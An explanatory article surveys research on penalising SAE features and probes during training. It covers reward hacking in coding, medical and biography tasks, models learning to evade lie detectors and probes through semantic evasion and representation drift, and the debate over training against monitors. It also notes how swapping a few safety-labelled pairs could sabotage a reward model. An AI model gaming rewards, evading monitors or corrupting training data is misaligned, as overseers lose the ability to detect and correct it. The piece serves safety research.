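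The researchers first trained a new reward network to distinguish a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning, which approximated what the training had rewarded. An SAE then split each of the network's scores into contributions from individual features. The researchers used known examples of reward hacking to look for features whose contributions were more than two standard deviations above normal. This divided the reward into a clean part and a hacking part.

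The simplest repair is to retrain the model on the clean part alone. A stronger one subtracts the hacking part as a penalty:

r′ = r_clean − η r_hack

They also tried setting a limit ε on the average hacking contribution and letting the penalty weight adjust itself:

λ ← max(0, λ + a(average r_hack − ε))

Suppose the limit is 0.2, the current average is 0.5, and the step size a is 0.1. The weight λ then rises by 0.03 at each step, and falls once the average drops below the limit. This avoids setting λ by hand, but the developer still has to choose the limit. A further version samples several answers, selects the one with the best penalised reward, and fine-tunes the model on it.

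The table shows how often the model refused harmless and harmful prompts after each method.

| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Clean part only | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Self-adjusting penalty | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Selection, then fine-tuning | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Removing the flawed incentive accounted for most of the improvement, and penalising it helped a little more. Selection followed by fine-tuning took about half the compute and, according to Beigi and colleagues, gave about 80% of the benefit. The method needs roughly 100–500 examples of the hacking behaviour, so a developer has to know what the problem looks like. The features belong to the reconstructed reward network, so the results don't show the effect of penalising features in the language model itself.

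### Finding the features that matter for safety

Before penalising a feature, a developer has to know whether it is more active in good answers or bad ones. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, measured this in two small reward models trained on about 102,000 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. They added up each feature's strength over the preferred answers (h⁺) and over the rejected ones (h⁻), reading the last token of each sentence, and calculated

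s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it stops rare features from getting extreme scores. If C is 20, a feature with totals of 30 and 10 scores 0.33, while one with totals of 3 and 0 scores only 0.13, even though it never fired on a rejected answer. GPT-4o then rated the highest-ranking features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating.

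The top-ranked feature shows why this check matters. Its score of +0.59 means it was more active in the preferred answers, even though GPT-4o described it as responding to content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. A likely reason, as with Claude 3 Sonnet's general harm feature, is that a good refusal often mentions the harm the model is refusing to support. A moderator might well choose to penalise this feature because of its label, which could make the model's answers less safe.

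To test whether the 32 features mattered, Shi and colleagues used them to find the training pairs with the clearest difference in safety, then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. They retrained the reward models and measured how well the models ranked answers to safety questions and ordinary chat. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

| Change to the training data | Safety | Chat |
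|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5% of pairs swapped at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5% chosen by reward difference | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5% chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features picked out pairs that strongly affected safety and had little to do with general quality. Swapping 0.5% of the pairs, or around 500, lowered the safety score to 83.1. Someone with access to the training data could use this method to sabotage a reward model while leaving its chat score intact.

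Using the features to improve the data had a much smaller effect. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. Doing the same with an SAE that had not been fine-tuned on safety data lowered the smaller model's score to 90.3.

### Changing what a model learns without a penalty

Features can also guide the choice of training examples. *Qwen-Scope* looked for safety-related features that the existing training data rarely activated, had a language model write new prompts from the feature labels, and kept only the prompts that activated the intended feature. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on 4,000 of these examples and 4,000 ordinary safety examples gave a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 ordinary examples.

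The improvement came from fewer mistaken refusals, which fell from 34.5% to 20.5% of harmless prompts. Harmful prompts succeeded slightly more often, with the rate rising from 22% to 24%. The change would therefore help users with harmless questions, but not a moderator who mainly wants to block harmful answers.

The same team used features to make rare failures more common during reinforcement learning. Models occasionally repeat the same text endlessly, but too rarely for training to correct it efficiently. The researchers amplified features linked to repetition to produce bad answers that the usual reward could then penalize. The features help create the examples but are not used to calculate the penalty.

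Preventative steering, introduced in 2025, also strengthens an unwanted trait during training. It uses a persona vector, a direction in activation space for a personality trait such as flattery. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding this vector during fine-tuning means the model no longer has to move in that direction itself to fit the data.

Suppose a dataset contains many flattering answers, and the model fits it best when its activations have a value of 3 along the flattery direction. Let u be the value the model produces itself and α the amount the developer adds. In a simple version, the loss is

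L = (u + α − 3)²

If the developer adds nothing, training moves u to 3. If α is 3, the loss is already zero at u = 0, so training doesn't push the model to become more flattering. When the developer removes the added vector after training, the model should be about as flattering as it was before training. If α is only 2, training still moves u to 1. A real model could also learn flattery along other directions, which this simple loss leaves out.

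Concept ablation fine-tuning, also from 2025, takes the unwanted direction away instead. During fine-tuning, the developer removes everything an activation contains along a direction d of length one:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

If h is (3, 2) and d is (1, 0), removing the direction d from h gives h′ = (0, 2). Later layers receive the same activation however large the first number was, so changing that number can't improve the loss through those layers, and training has to fit the data in some other way. The developer stops removing the direction after fine-tuning.

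The direction can come from an SAE feature, so this method can use features in training without rewarding the model for a low detector score. But it depends on finding the right directions. If an SAE has split a concept such as insecure code across several features and the developer removes only one, training can still use the rest.

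## Does a penalty remove the behaviour or only hide it from the detector?

A penalty can do either. In some experiments the models became more honest, and in others they kept misbehaving in ways the detector missed. The outcome depends largely on how many violations the detector catches and how strongly the training rewards those it misses. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments with probes rather than SAE features.

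### Why a silent detector is hard to interpret

A linear probe's score, w · h, measures only how far an activation h extends along the probe's direction w. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, w is (1, 0) and the threshold is 2.

| Model | Activation | Probe score | Does it cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, honest answer | (0, 1) | 0 | No |
| Original, cheating answer | (3, 1) | 3 | Yes |
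| Trained, concept absent | (0, 1) | 0 | No |
| Trained, concept re-encoded | (0, 4) | 0 | Yes |

Both trained models get a score of 0. In the last row, the information that used to be in the first number has moved to the second, where later layers can still read it. In general, adding any vector u that is perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged:

w · (h + u) = w · h + w · u = w · h

An activation with 4,096 numbers has 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to w, so a real model has many directions in which to re-encode a concept. A partial turn can also be enough. If the concept's direction turns away from w by an angle φ, a score of 3 shrinks to 3 cos φ, which falls below 2 once φ exceeds about 48 degrees.

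Developers need other evidence to tell whether a concept is absent or has been re-encoded. They can check what the model writes, or train a new probe on the fine-tuned model's activations. Wehner and Fritz (2025) did both in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on toxic comments and added a toxicity probe's output to the loss. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, a difference of only three replies on their 100 test prompts.

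The penalised probe had an AUC of 0.942 on the new activations, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. A newly trained probe reached 0.973, so the model still represented toxicity clearly, but along slightly different directions (last row of the table). The experiment used one training run per method, and Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy.

### Reward hacking under a penalty

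In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested penalties in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks whose rewards had a loophole.

| Task | What the developers wanted | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Correct solutions to programming problems | The model could replace the function that tested its code |
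| Medical chat | Agreement with a physician's answer | Half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis |
| Biography | Accurate, detailed and well-written paragraphs | Detail counted double, so invented facts could pay |

The model found these loopholes without being prompted or fine-tuned to do so. The researchers ran every experiment with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. In the coding task, they counted a run as hacking if hacked answers outnumbered correct ones, or if the model gave fewer than half as many correct answers as before training.

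Every coding run without a monitor ended in hacking. The researchers then applied a fixed penalty whenever a monitor flagged an answer. One monitor was an attention probe trained on examples of deception from unrelated datasets. The other was Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model that judged the text of each answer. The researchers set both monitors' thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on validation data.

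The models still hacked in most runs, whichever monitor was used. When the researchers closed the loophole and tested the models again, those trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both groups did worse than models trained without the loophole.

### When hacking pays despite the penalty

The coding rewards help explain this result. Code that compiled earned 0.5 and passing the tests earned another 3, while a flag subtracted 3. A successful hack therefore earned 3.5 minus the expected penalty. When hacking began to increase rapidly, honest attempts solved about 35% of the problems, so they earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 on average, minus the expected penalty from false alarms.

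Wong and colleagues use these numbers for a monitor that is right 90% of the time, which makes hacking worth 0.8 and honest work about 1.25. The same sum works for any monitor, although what follows is a rough extension of their arithmetic and not a result from their paper. With d as the monitor's recall on hacks and F as its false-positive rate,

hacking earns 3.5 − 3d, honest work earns 1.55 − 3F

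Hacking and not hacking have the same expected reward when d = 0.65 + F, where d is the monitor's recall and F is its false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 5%, hacking has the higher expected reward if the monitor detects fewer than 70% of hacks.

Neither monitor reached its break-even point on a test set of coding answers before training.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall needed | Hacking earns | Honest work earns |
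|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.51 | 9.6% | 0.75 | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Judge | 0.67 | 3.5% | 0.69 | 1.48 | 1.45 |

The probe's false-positive rate was higher here because the researchers had set its threshold on other data. By this estimate, hacking increased expected reward substantially under the probe and slightly under the judge, even if the model never learned to avoid detection. So the fact that most runs hacked is not, by itself, evidence of evasion. This simplified calculation assumes that every attempted hack works and that the monitor's recall stays the same throughout training.

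### Using errors the detector already had

Recall often falls during training, because the model can shift towards violations that the detector misses. Suppose a detector catches 95% of one kind of hack and 20% of another, and 80% of the model's hacks are of the first kind. The detector's recall is then 80%, well above the break-even point. But if the model learns to use only the second kind, recall falls to 20% and each hack earns 2.9 on average, about twice as much as honest work.

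Wong and colleagues call it semantic evasion when a model shifts to writing answers of a kind the detector has always misclassified. The model can do this without changing its internal representations.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers simulated monitors by flipping some of the correct labels at random, so the errors had no pattern for the model to learn. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy reduced hacking at least as well as the real probe and judge, and left the models at least as good at solving problems. Before training, the real probe was 76% accurate and the judge 86%. A detector's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty.

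The judge's errors had patterns. In the first three runs, its accuracy fell by 43% during training. Three other judges not used in training became 30–34% less accurate on the same answers, so a developer who checked the results with a different judge could also be misled. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were both about 85% accurate before training, but models trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the problems after training, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen.

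### A lie detector that produced honest and dishonest models

A lie-detection experiment gives clearer evidence that models can learn which of a detector's errors to exploit. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. They trained a linear probe on a small part of the data to detect lies in Llama 3.1 8B, and used it to help label the rest. The reward was 1 for a truthful reply, −1 for a lie the probe caught, and 2 for a lie it missed.

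A model that lied without regard to the detector would earn 2 − 3d on average, where d is the detector's recall. Telling the truth earns 1, so lying this way would earn more only if recall were below one third. But when Cundy and Gleave used reinforcement learning, models lied more than 85% of the time once recall dropped below about 70–75%. In one run, the model lied in 93% of its answers at a recall of 57%, although a randomly chosen lie would have earned only 0.29 on average. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to tell the kind of lies that the detector missed.

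The detector had labelled the data before this training began, using the original model's activations. Changes to the trained model's activations could not affect those labels, so the model could avoid detection only through its wording. Almost all the lies in that run scored below the threshold, but many still scored much higher than truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also produced more false alarms.

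Under other conditions, the same method produced mostly honest models. With a recall of 95%, one model lied in only 8% of its answers, compared with 22% for Llama before any of this training. Stronger regularisation also helped. Here the developer subtracts a charge for moving away from an earlier, mostly honest version of the model:

J = R − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

R is the reward, D_KL measures how much the answers' probabilities differ between the trained model π and the earlier model π₀, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalised. At a recall of about 70%, the share of lies fell towards zero as β increased. With a small β, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies, and they became increasingly repetitive.

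Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gave less extreme results. It trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, so the model doesn't generate new answers during training and has less chance to learn what escapes the detector. At realistic levels of recall, fewer than 25% of the trained model's answers were lies, which is much better than 85% but not clearly better than the original Llama's 22%.

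Wehner and Fritz also tried DPO, using a probe to choose the less toxic of several answers. This reduced toxic replies from 23% to 14%, and a newly trained probe could still detect toxicity with an AUC of 0.926. When they used a text classifier to choose the answers instead, toxic replies fell to 11%, but the new probe's AUC was only 0.770. In this single run, training on the probe's choices harmed detection less than training on the classifier's. Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether the model had stopped representing toxic ideas internally or only stopped writing them.

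### Representation drift

Wong and colleagues also looked for changes inside the model. They took the answers written by the trained model and scored them twice with the same probe, once using the trained model's activations and once using the original model's. The difference is called representation drift:

drift = s(h_trained(x)) − s(h_original(x))

The text x is the same in both cases, so a change in wording cannot cause drift. The probe's scores ran from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.48 in the coding task. If a hacked answer scores 0.60 on the original activations and the drift is −0.24, it scores 0.36 on the new activations, which is below the threshold, and is not penalised.

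The researchers found an average drift of −0.24 with the ordinary probe. For comparison, they trained an in-domain probe on hacked and honest answers from three earlier runs of the same coding task, then used it as a penalty in repeats of those three runs and in seven runs with new seeds.

| Probe | Seeds | Average drift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
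| In-domain | The three used to build it | 0.0 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| In-domain | Seven new ones | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |

The in-domain probe suppressed hacking in both groups, and none of the repeated runs ended in hacking. But on the new seeds its scores drifted at least as much as the ordinary probe's, even though the task was the same and little but the data order had changed. To avoid drift this way, a developer would have to complete a training run, build a probe from it and repeat the run exactly. Wong and colleagues think this would take too much computation for most real training.

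In the runs with the ordinary probe, the models first escaped detection through semantic evasion, and drift appeared only after hacking had become the main behaviour. A developer who examined only the final model might wrongly conclude that the hacking began because of the drift.

The drift was also concentrated around the monitored layer. The penalty came from a probe at layer 22, and the researchers tracked four similar probes at other layers. Scores fell substantially at layer 22 and somewhat at layer 18, didn't change at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. An unpenalised probe at a distant layer might therefore keep working after the penalised one fails, although this result comes from one small model.

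In one run, the model never began to hack, but after training with the penalty the probe would miss about half of any hacks that appeared later. The probe had a low threshold, and at first it wrongly flagged about 60% of answers. By the end of training the flags had almost disappeared, but the drift had reached about −0.2. On a stored set of hacked answers from other runs, the probe's recall was 89% with the original model's activations and 48% with the trained model's.

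### Can a reward penalty cause drift?

Researchers disagree about this. Wong and colleagues present their result as contrary to *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), in which Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues introduced the measure of drift. That study also trained models on coding tasks with deception probes, and found that the models changed their representations when the probe was part of the loss. According to Wong and colleagues, it did not find that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to cause this change.

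There is a good mathematical reason to doubt that it would be. When a reward depends on the model's activations, changing the weights θ affects the average reward in two ways:

∇J = Σ_y r(y) ∇π(y) + Σ_y π(y) ∇r(y)

The first sum changes how likely the model is to write each answer y. The second changes the reward for a given answer, including by lowering the probe's score on the same text. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first sum and treats each reward as a fixed number. Only a loss penalty directly pushes activations away from the probe's direction.

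Drift could still occur as a side effect. The same weights produce both the answers and the activations, so an update that makes low-scoring answers more likely could also lower the probe's score on other text. Wong and colleagues show that drift happened but don't establish the mechanism.

Two of their findings suggest that the penalty caused the drift. The drift was strongest at the monitored layer, whereas a general effect of training would probably have been spread more evenly across layers. When the researchers discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them, models still learned to hack but there was no drift, so hacking alone doesn't seem to cause it.

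The two studies' results may also differ because their experiments did. Wong and colleagues say that earlier experiments, including that of Taufeeque and colleagues, encouraged hacking with prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties, while theirs did not. The type of probe and the strength of regularisation could also matter. Repeating both experiments with the same probe and task would help to settle the question.

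Until then, a developer can't assume that a reward penalty is safe just because no gradient passes through the detector. When Goodfire used probe scores as rewards, it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. This rules out drift in the scores but not semantic evasion.

### Stronger penalties and discarded answers

If the penalty is too small to outweigh the reward from hacking, one remedy is to increase it. Wong and colleagues measured the size of the penalties relative to the other rewards in the first 20 training steps, before hacking emerged. Runs with relatively larger penalties hacked less often (correlation −0.65), but larger penalties also went with more negative drift in the probe runs, though this correlation was weaker (−0.24).

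Small or infrequent penalties barely reduced hacking. Hacking still earned more reward than the penalties took away, so the model didn't need to evade the monitor. At the other extreme, the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, so that nearly every answer lost some reward. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped trying to solve the problems and wrote useless answers that the probe scored as harmless. Across all the degenerate runs with probes, the average drift was −0.62.

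An alternative is screening, which excludes every flagged answer from training, so a flagged hack is neither rewarded nor penalised. This gives the model less information about what triggers the detector, which may be why screening with a probe caused no drift. It didn't stop semantic evasion, because training still rewarded the hacks that the probe missed. With the judge, screening was no better than a penalty.

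Even when the researchers used the correct labels as a perfect detector and screened out every successful hack, four of ten runs still ended in hacking. The labels covered only answers that passed because of the replaced test function, so screening left in answers that replaced the function but also solved the problem properly. Because these earned the full reward, the model could learn to replace the function without ever being rewarded for a labelled hack. Screening only removes the labelled hacks, whereas a penalty on them would have pushed the model away from replacing the function.

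### Making honest work pay better

The incentive calculation also suggests changing the task. If the model can solve a share q of the problems honestly, hacking and honest work earn the same when

d = 1 − q + F

With q at 35% and a false-positive rate of 5%, this gives the required recall of 0.70 from before. If the model can solve half the problems, the required recall falls to 0.55. The judge's recall of 0.67 would then be enough, but the probe's 0.51 would still be too low.

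Wong and colleagues' results also support this. They compared the standard coding problems, of which the original model solved about 20%, with an easier set, of which it solved about 49%. Without any monitor, hacking became dominant in all the runs on the standard set and in 60% of those on the easier set, where it also began about 70 steps later on average. The researchers doubled the length of training to check whether the easier problems had only delayed hacking, and the results hardly changed.

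The researchers combined these lessons in the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the detectors' thresholds to raise recall, replaced some of the hardest training examples with easier ones, switched to a more capable judge, and used the probe for screening.

| Task and monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction in hacking | Down 22.4 percentage points |
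| Medical, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

The reductions are relative to training without a monitor. In the medical task, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of models trained without the loophole, and accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. The probe achieved this although it was a weak detector, with an AUC of 0.65. Its new threshold raised recall from 18% to 75% but also flagged 48% of the harmless answers. Screening can tolerate this many false alarms because they only remove some training data.

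A probe's recall can fall when the model's behaviour changes. The biography probe caught 68% of hacked answers in the test data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to hack during training. The improved judge stopped the hacking, but models trained with it still got only 32% of their factual claims right on average, compared with 11% for models trained without a monitor and 49% for models trained without the loophole.

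So the improved designs did change what the models wrote, based on checks of the answers rather than on the detectors. The study covers only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and the researchers knew each loophole in advance. They judged that no method completely prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

### What might carry over to SAE features

These experiments based their penalties on probes and language-model judges, so applying their results to SAE features is an inference. The geometry is the same, though, because a feature does not activate if the model moves the concept to a direction perpendicular to the feature's encoder row.

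Features may be easier to evade than a linear probe in some respects. The break-even calculation depends on recall, and a single feature often misses text that fits its label. When Cundy and Gleave built a lie detector from 1,598 features whose labels concerned deception, its AUC was 0.903, compared with 0.993 for their linear probe. They did not train a model against it, but a detector with lower recall at the same false-positive rate would penalise fewer lies. Feature splitting would also let the model shift towards features the developer has not penalised, without developing a new representation.

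A feature's threshold could hide evasion that a probe's score would still show. Cundy and Gleave could have caught more lies by lowering the probe's threshold, because the lies still had raised scores. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1.5, and training lowers its pre-activation on fraudulent text from 3.2 to 1.4. The feature's strength is then exactly zero, as it is on harmless text, so a developer would see the difference only by recording the pre-activation.

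An SAE has thousands of features that the developer has not penalised. If a concept moves to a direction that one of them represents, that feature may become active and hint at where the concept went. If it moves to a direction that the SAE does not represent, the reconstruction error may grow. Ordinary fine-tuning can cause both changes, so neither would prove that the model had evaded the penalty.

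Deng and colleagues' penalty on language features is the most direct evidence that penalising SAE features can change behaviour. The penalty was part of the loss, the kind most likely to cause re-encoding, yet the model produced unwanted Chinese less often. This could be checked by reading the text, without relying on the features. Developers often have no equally independent check for fraud or deception.

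## Should features used as safety monitors be kept out of training?

If developers leave a feature out of training, they can later use it to check what the training did. Researchers disagree about whether penalizing a feature's activation is ever worth losing that check. Much of the debate has taken place on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It covers interpretability tools in general, which are methods of reading a model's internal workings, including SAE features and probes.

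### The case for abstaining

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unwanted thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for thoughts that are harder to detect. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz turned this argument into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on what an interpretability tool shows about that process. Developers need the tool to detect misbehavior, and he argues that training against it teaches the model to defeat it.

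His main evidence concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model when a monitor found signs of reward hacking in this text. Early in training, the penalised model was more capable than one trained without the penalty, and it hacked no more. Later, it kept hacking but wrote reasoning that looked harmless. OpenAI recommended against putting strong direct pressure on chains of thought.

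Whether a penalty leads to evasion is an empirical question, and experiments with probes produced evasion under some conditions but not others. But even when the penalty works, the penalised detector becomes a weaker test, because training lowers its score whether the model drops the behaviour or learns to evade the detector.

Matt MacDermott illustrates the difference with a calculation described in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026). Suppose only 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers keep the test out of training and discard every model that fails it, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

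0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Now suppose developers instead penalise models during training for failing the monitor, and a misaligned model can learn to pass with only a tiny change to its weights. Nearly every model then passes, so the chance that a passing model is misaligned stays near 10%.

The calculation also shows that developers who abstain would need five or six complete training runs, on average, to get a passing model, because only 18% pass. It assumes that the test is trivially easy to evade and that each new attempt has an independent chance of success. If all of a company's training methods fail for the same reason, repeating them won't help.

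Mowshowitz would restrict even milder uses of a monitor, such as only finding flawed training tasks so that developers can repair them, because any decision based on its results puts some pressure on the model. OpenAI's researchers noted that repairing tasks this way could leave the model with just the hacks the monitor misses, although they had found no evidence of this.

### How easily can a model satisfy the penalty?

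williawa (2026), in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, accepts Yudkowsky's point but argues that some methods reduce misbehaviour a lot while barely damaging the detector. Suppose a model writes 32 answers and an accurate probe flags 16 of them for reward hacking. Nearly all the others are honest, so a reward penalty mostly reinforces honesty. A penalty in the loss is riskier, because training can satisfy it by slightly rotating one direction in activation space, which is much easier than changing a complicated behaviour.

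The argument about reward penalties needs a probe that is accurate on the answers the model actually writes. If a share π of the answers are hacks, and the probe has recall R and false-positive rate F, the share of unflagged answers that are hacks is

π(1 − R) / (π(1 − R) + (1 − π)(1 − F))

If half the answers are hacked and the monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, then 5% of the answers it doesn't flag are hacked. With the recall of 51% and false-positive rate of 9.6% that Wong and colleagues measured for their coding probe, the share is 35%, so training would reinforce a good deal of hacking from the start.

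Even a very accurate probe may not prevent hacking over a long training run, because the hacks it misses can get more reward than honest answers. Suppose an honest answer gets a reward of 1, a caught hack 0 and a missed hack 2. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by 2 to the power of its reward, then rescales the frequencies to total 100%. Missed hacks therefore double each round relative to honest answers, while caught hacks halve.

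| Rounds of training | Honest | Caught hacks | Missed hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| 2 | 71% | 17% | 11% |
| 4 | 59% | 4% | 38% |
| 6 | 28% | 0.4% | 72% |

Total hacking falls at first and then rises to 72%, while the share of flagged answers keeps falling. Mowshowitz describes a similar sequence in OpenAI's experiment, where the model first avoided the penalty by not hacking and later learned to fool the monitor. The outcome changes if hacks that the monitor misses earn less reward than honest answers, or if the model never produces such hacks for training to reinforce. williawa's argument is therefore most convincing for short training runs on tasks where honest work earns a high reward.

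The prediction that a loss penalty will fail is also empirical, and Deng and colleagues' penalty on language features is at least one exception.

williawa also concedes that the argument probably fails for a superintelligent model that actively reasons about how to fool the probe.

### Separating what a model believes from what it wants

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. He thinks straightforward training of them on interpretability signals is almost certainly a bad idea, unless the tools someday become so good that unwanted thoughts cannot escape detection. He defends using these signals in training for a different design, based on the human brain.

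People can feel compassion for a distant friend just because they believe the friend is suffering. Byrnes infers from this that the brain's reward system responds to activity inside the brain's learned model of the world, so the reward system acts as a kind of interpretability tool used in training. In his account, using the tool in training doesn't make it unreliable, because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. The reward directly changes only desires, so it doesn't push beliefs into a form that the reward system can't detect.

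He later weakened this claim in a footnote, which describes the same problem as semantic evasion. If a system already has a deceptive plan that would not set off the detector, the reward wouldn't create that plan, but would make it more common if the system happened to try it. Partly hidden plans might also earn partial rewards and lead the system step by step to fully hidden ones.

To apply the defence to a language model, developers would have to find or create weights that hold its desires but not its beliefs, and let the reward change only those. One commenter suggested gradient routing, which limits the weights a training signal can change, but added that such weights may not exist. Byrnes also does not consider human compassion fully reliable, so the brain is at best a reason to study this design.

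Running the reward probe on a frozen copy of the model, as Goodfire did, gives part of the same protection. But a probe on the copy can't detect a plan that the model being trained forms and never puts into words.

### Is training on internals different from other training?

Neel Nanda argued in a 2026 Alignment Forum post that research on using model internals in training is reasonable. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the core of his case. He argues that developers can't measure good behaviour directly, so all safety training optimises a substitute, such as a judge's rating of the answer. He sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs and forbid it for internals. He also thinks some goals may be easier to specify using internals, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model knowing it is being watched.

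Bronson Schoen replied that the important difference is whether a held-out detector remains. Developers who train on answers can still check the chain of thought, and those who train on the chain of thought can still check the activations. Developers who train on activations may have nothing left to check if the warning signs disappear. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, so if linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or probes for other concepts might still work.

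Training against one tool and measuring the damage to the others could settle most of this disagreement. But Schoen and Nanda also disagree about what should happen until then. Schoen expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody proves that it hides misbehaviour, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda thinks this would be easy to prove if the problem were real. He adds that critics would have to show that the damaged tool was important, and in his view internals have so far proved important only in probes for misuse.

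SAE features usually detect known concepts no better than linear probes do, so developers would often lose little by giving up a feature as a monitor. But a feature that misses many violations gives the model more opportunities to evade a penalty on that feature.

Kaufmann and colleagues offer a way to predict the damage, although they tested it only on chains of thought. According to their abstract, which the same post quotes, they divide the reward into a part that depends on the final answer and a part that depends on the reasoning. These parts can support each other, be unrelated or conflict. The reasoning became harder to monitor when the two parts conflicted.

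If this carries over to features, penalising Chinese features in English text should be fairly safe, because the model rarely needs Chinese to do well on an English task. Penalising a deception feature would be much riskier on a task where the model can score higher by lying.

### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using features to control what a model learns from each training example. The developer runs the example through the model and computes the gradient g_t, the slope of the loss with respect to the activation for token t. The next step measures how far this gradient lies along each feature's direction d_i, multiplies the result by the feature's strength f_i, and averages over the T tokens:

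a_i = (1/T) Σ_t f_i(t) (d_i · g_t)

A large positive or negative value suggests that the example would strongly affect feature i. Goodfire illustrates this with a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. The features with the largest values are for arithmetic and pirate speech, but others are for encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". The developer, or a language model following written principles, could then accept the arithmetic and reject the rest.

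Rejecting a lesson is harder than identifying it. The obvious method removes the feature's direction from the gradient:

g′ = g − (g · d_i) d_i

Goodfire concedes that this eventually fails, because the model finds another way to express the concept. Suppose two numbers in the model, x and y, both contribute to pirate speech, and the training text gives the loss

L = (x + y − 3)²

If the developer prevents training from changing x, the gradient for y remains, so training raises y from 0 to 3 and the model still talks like a pirate.

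Goodfire therefore looks for methods that work with the training signal, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients). It names preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning among its inspirations. It reports that models have so far not learned to get around some of its methods during training, and that the hallucination probe still worked on the trained model's activations. The results are encouraging, but Goodfire has a commercial interest in them.

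Critics reply that splitting up the gradient solves the problem only if developers can identify and correctly interpret every part. Otherwise, they argue, the training pressure moves to the parts that nobody understands. The concern is well founded for SAEs, because their reconstructions leave out some of the activation and a feature may miss text that fits its label.

However, Goodfire may not need complete understanding. In the example above, if a developer adds 3 to x during training, as in preventative steering, the model has nothing to gain by changing y, even if the developer doesn't know y exists. But Goodfire's approach depends on removing the whole incentive to learn the unwanted behaviour, which may be much harder for deception than for pirate speech.

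### Training on some detectors and holding others back

A compromise is to use some interpretability tools in training and reserve others for testing. Goodfire suggests training with SAEs and other tools that need little compute, because tools used in training have to run constantly. Developers would keep tools that need more compute for a thorough test before release. These might include activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that investigate a model at length.

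Goodfire's plan would assign SAE features to training. But Anthropic experimented with SAEs, as well as activation oracles, to test the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. A company that followed Goodfire's plan would have to decide in advance which tools to give up as independent checks.

Keeping a detector out of training helps only if it catches what the detector used in training misses. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of a model's lies, and 15% of the lies escape both. Training against one detector might leave only the 20% of lies that it misses. The held-out detector would catch a quarter of these, down from 80% of all lies before training. If the detectors' errors were independent, it would still catch 80%.

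MacDermott's example shows how much independence is worth. With a second held-out test that is just as accurate and makes independent errors, the chance that a passing model is aligned rises from 50% to 90%:

0.1 × 0.9² / (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.9

If the second test makes the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 50%.

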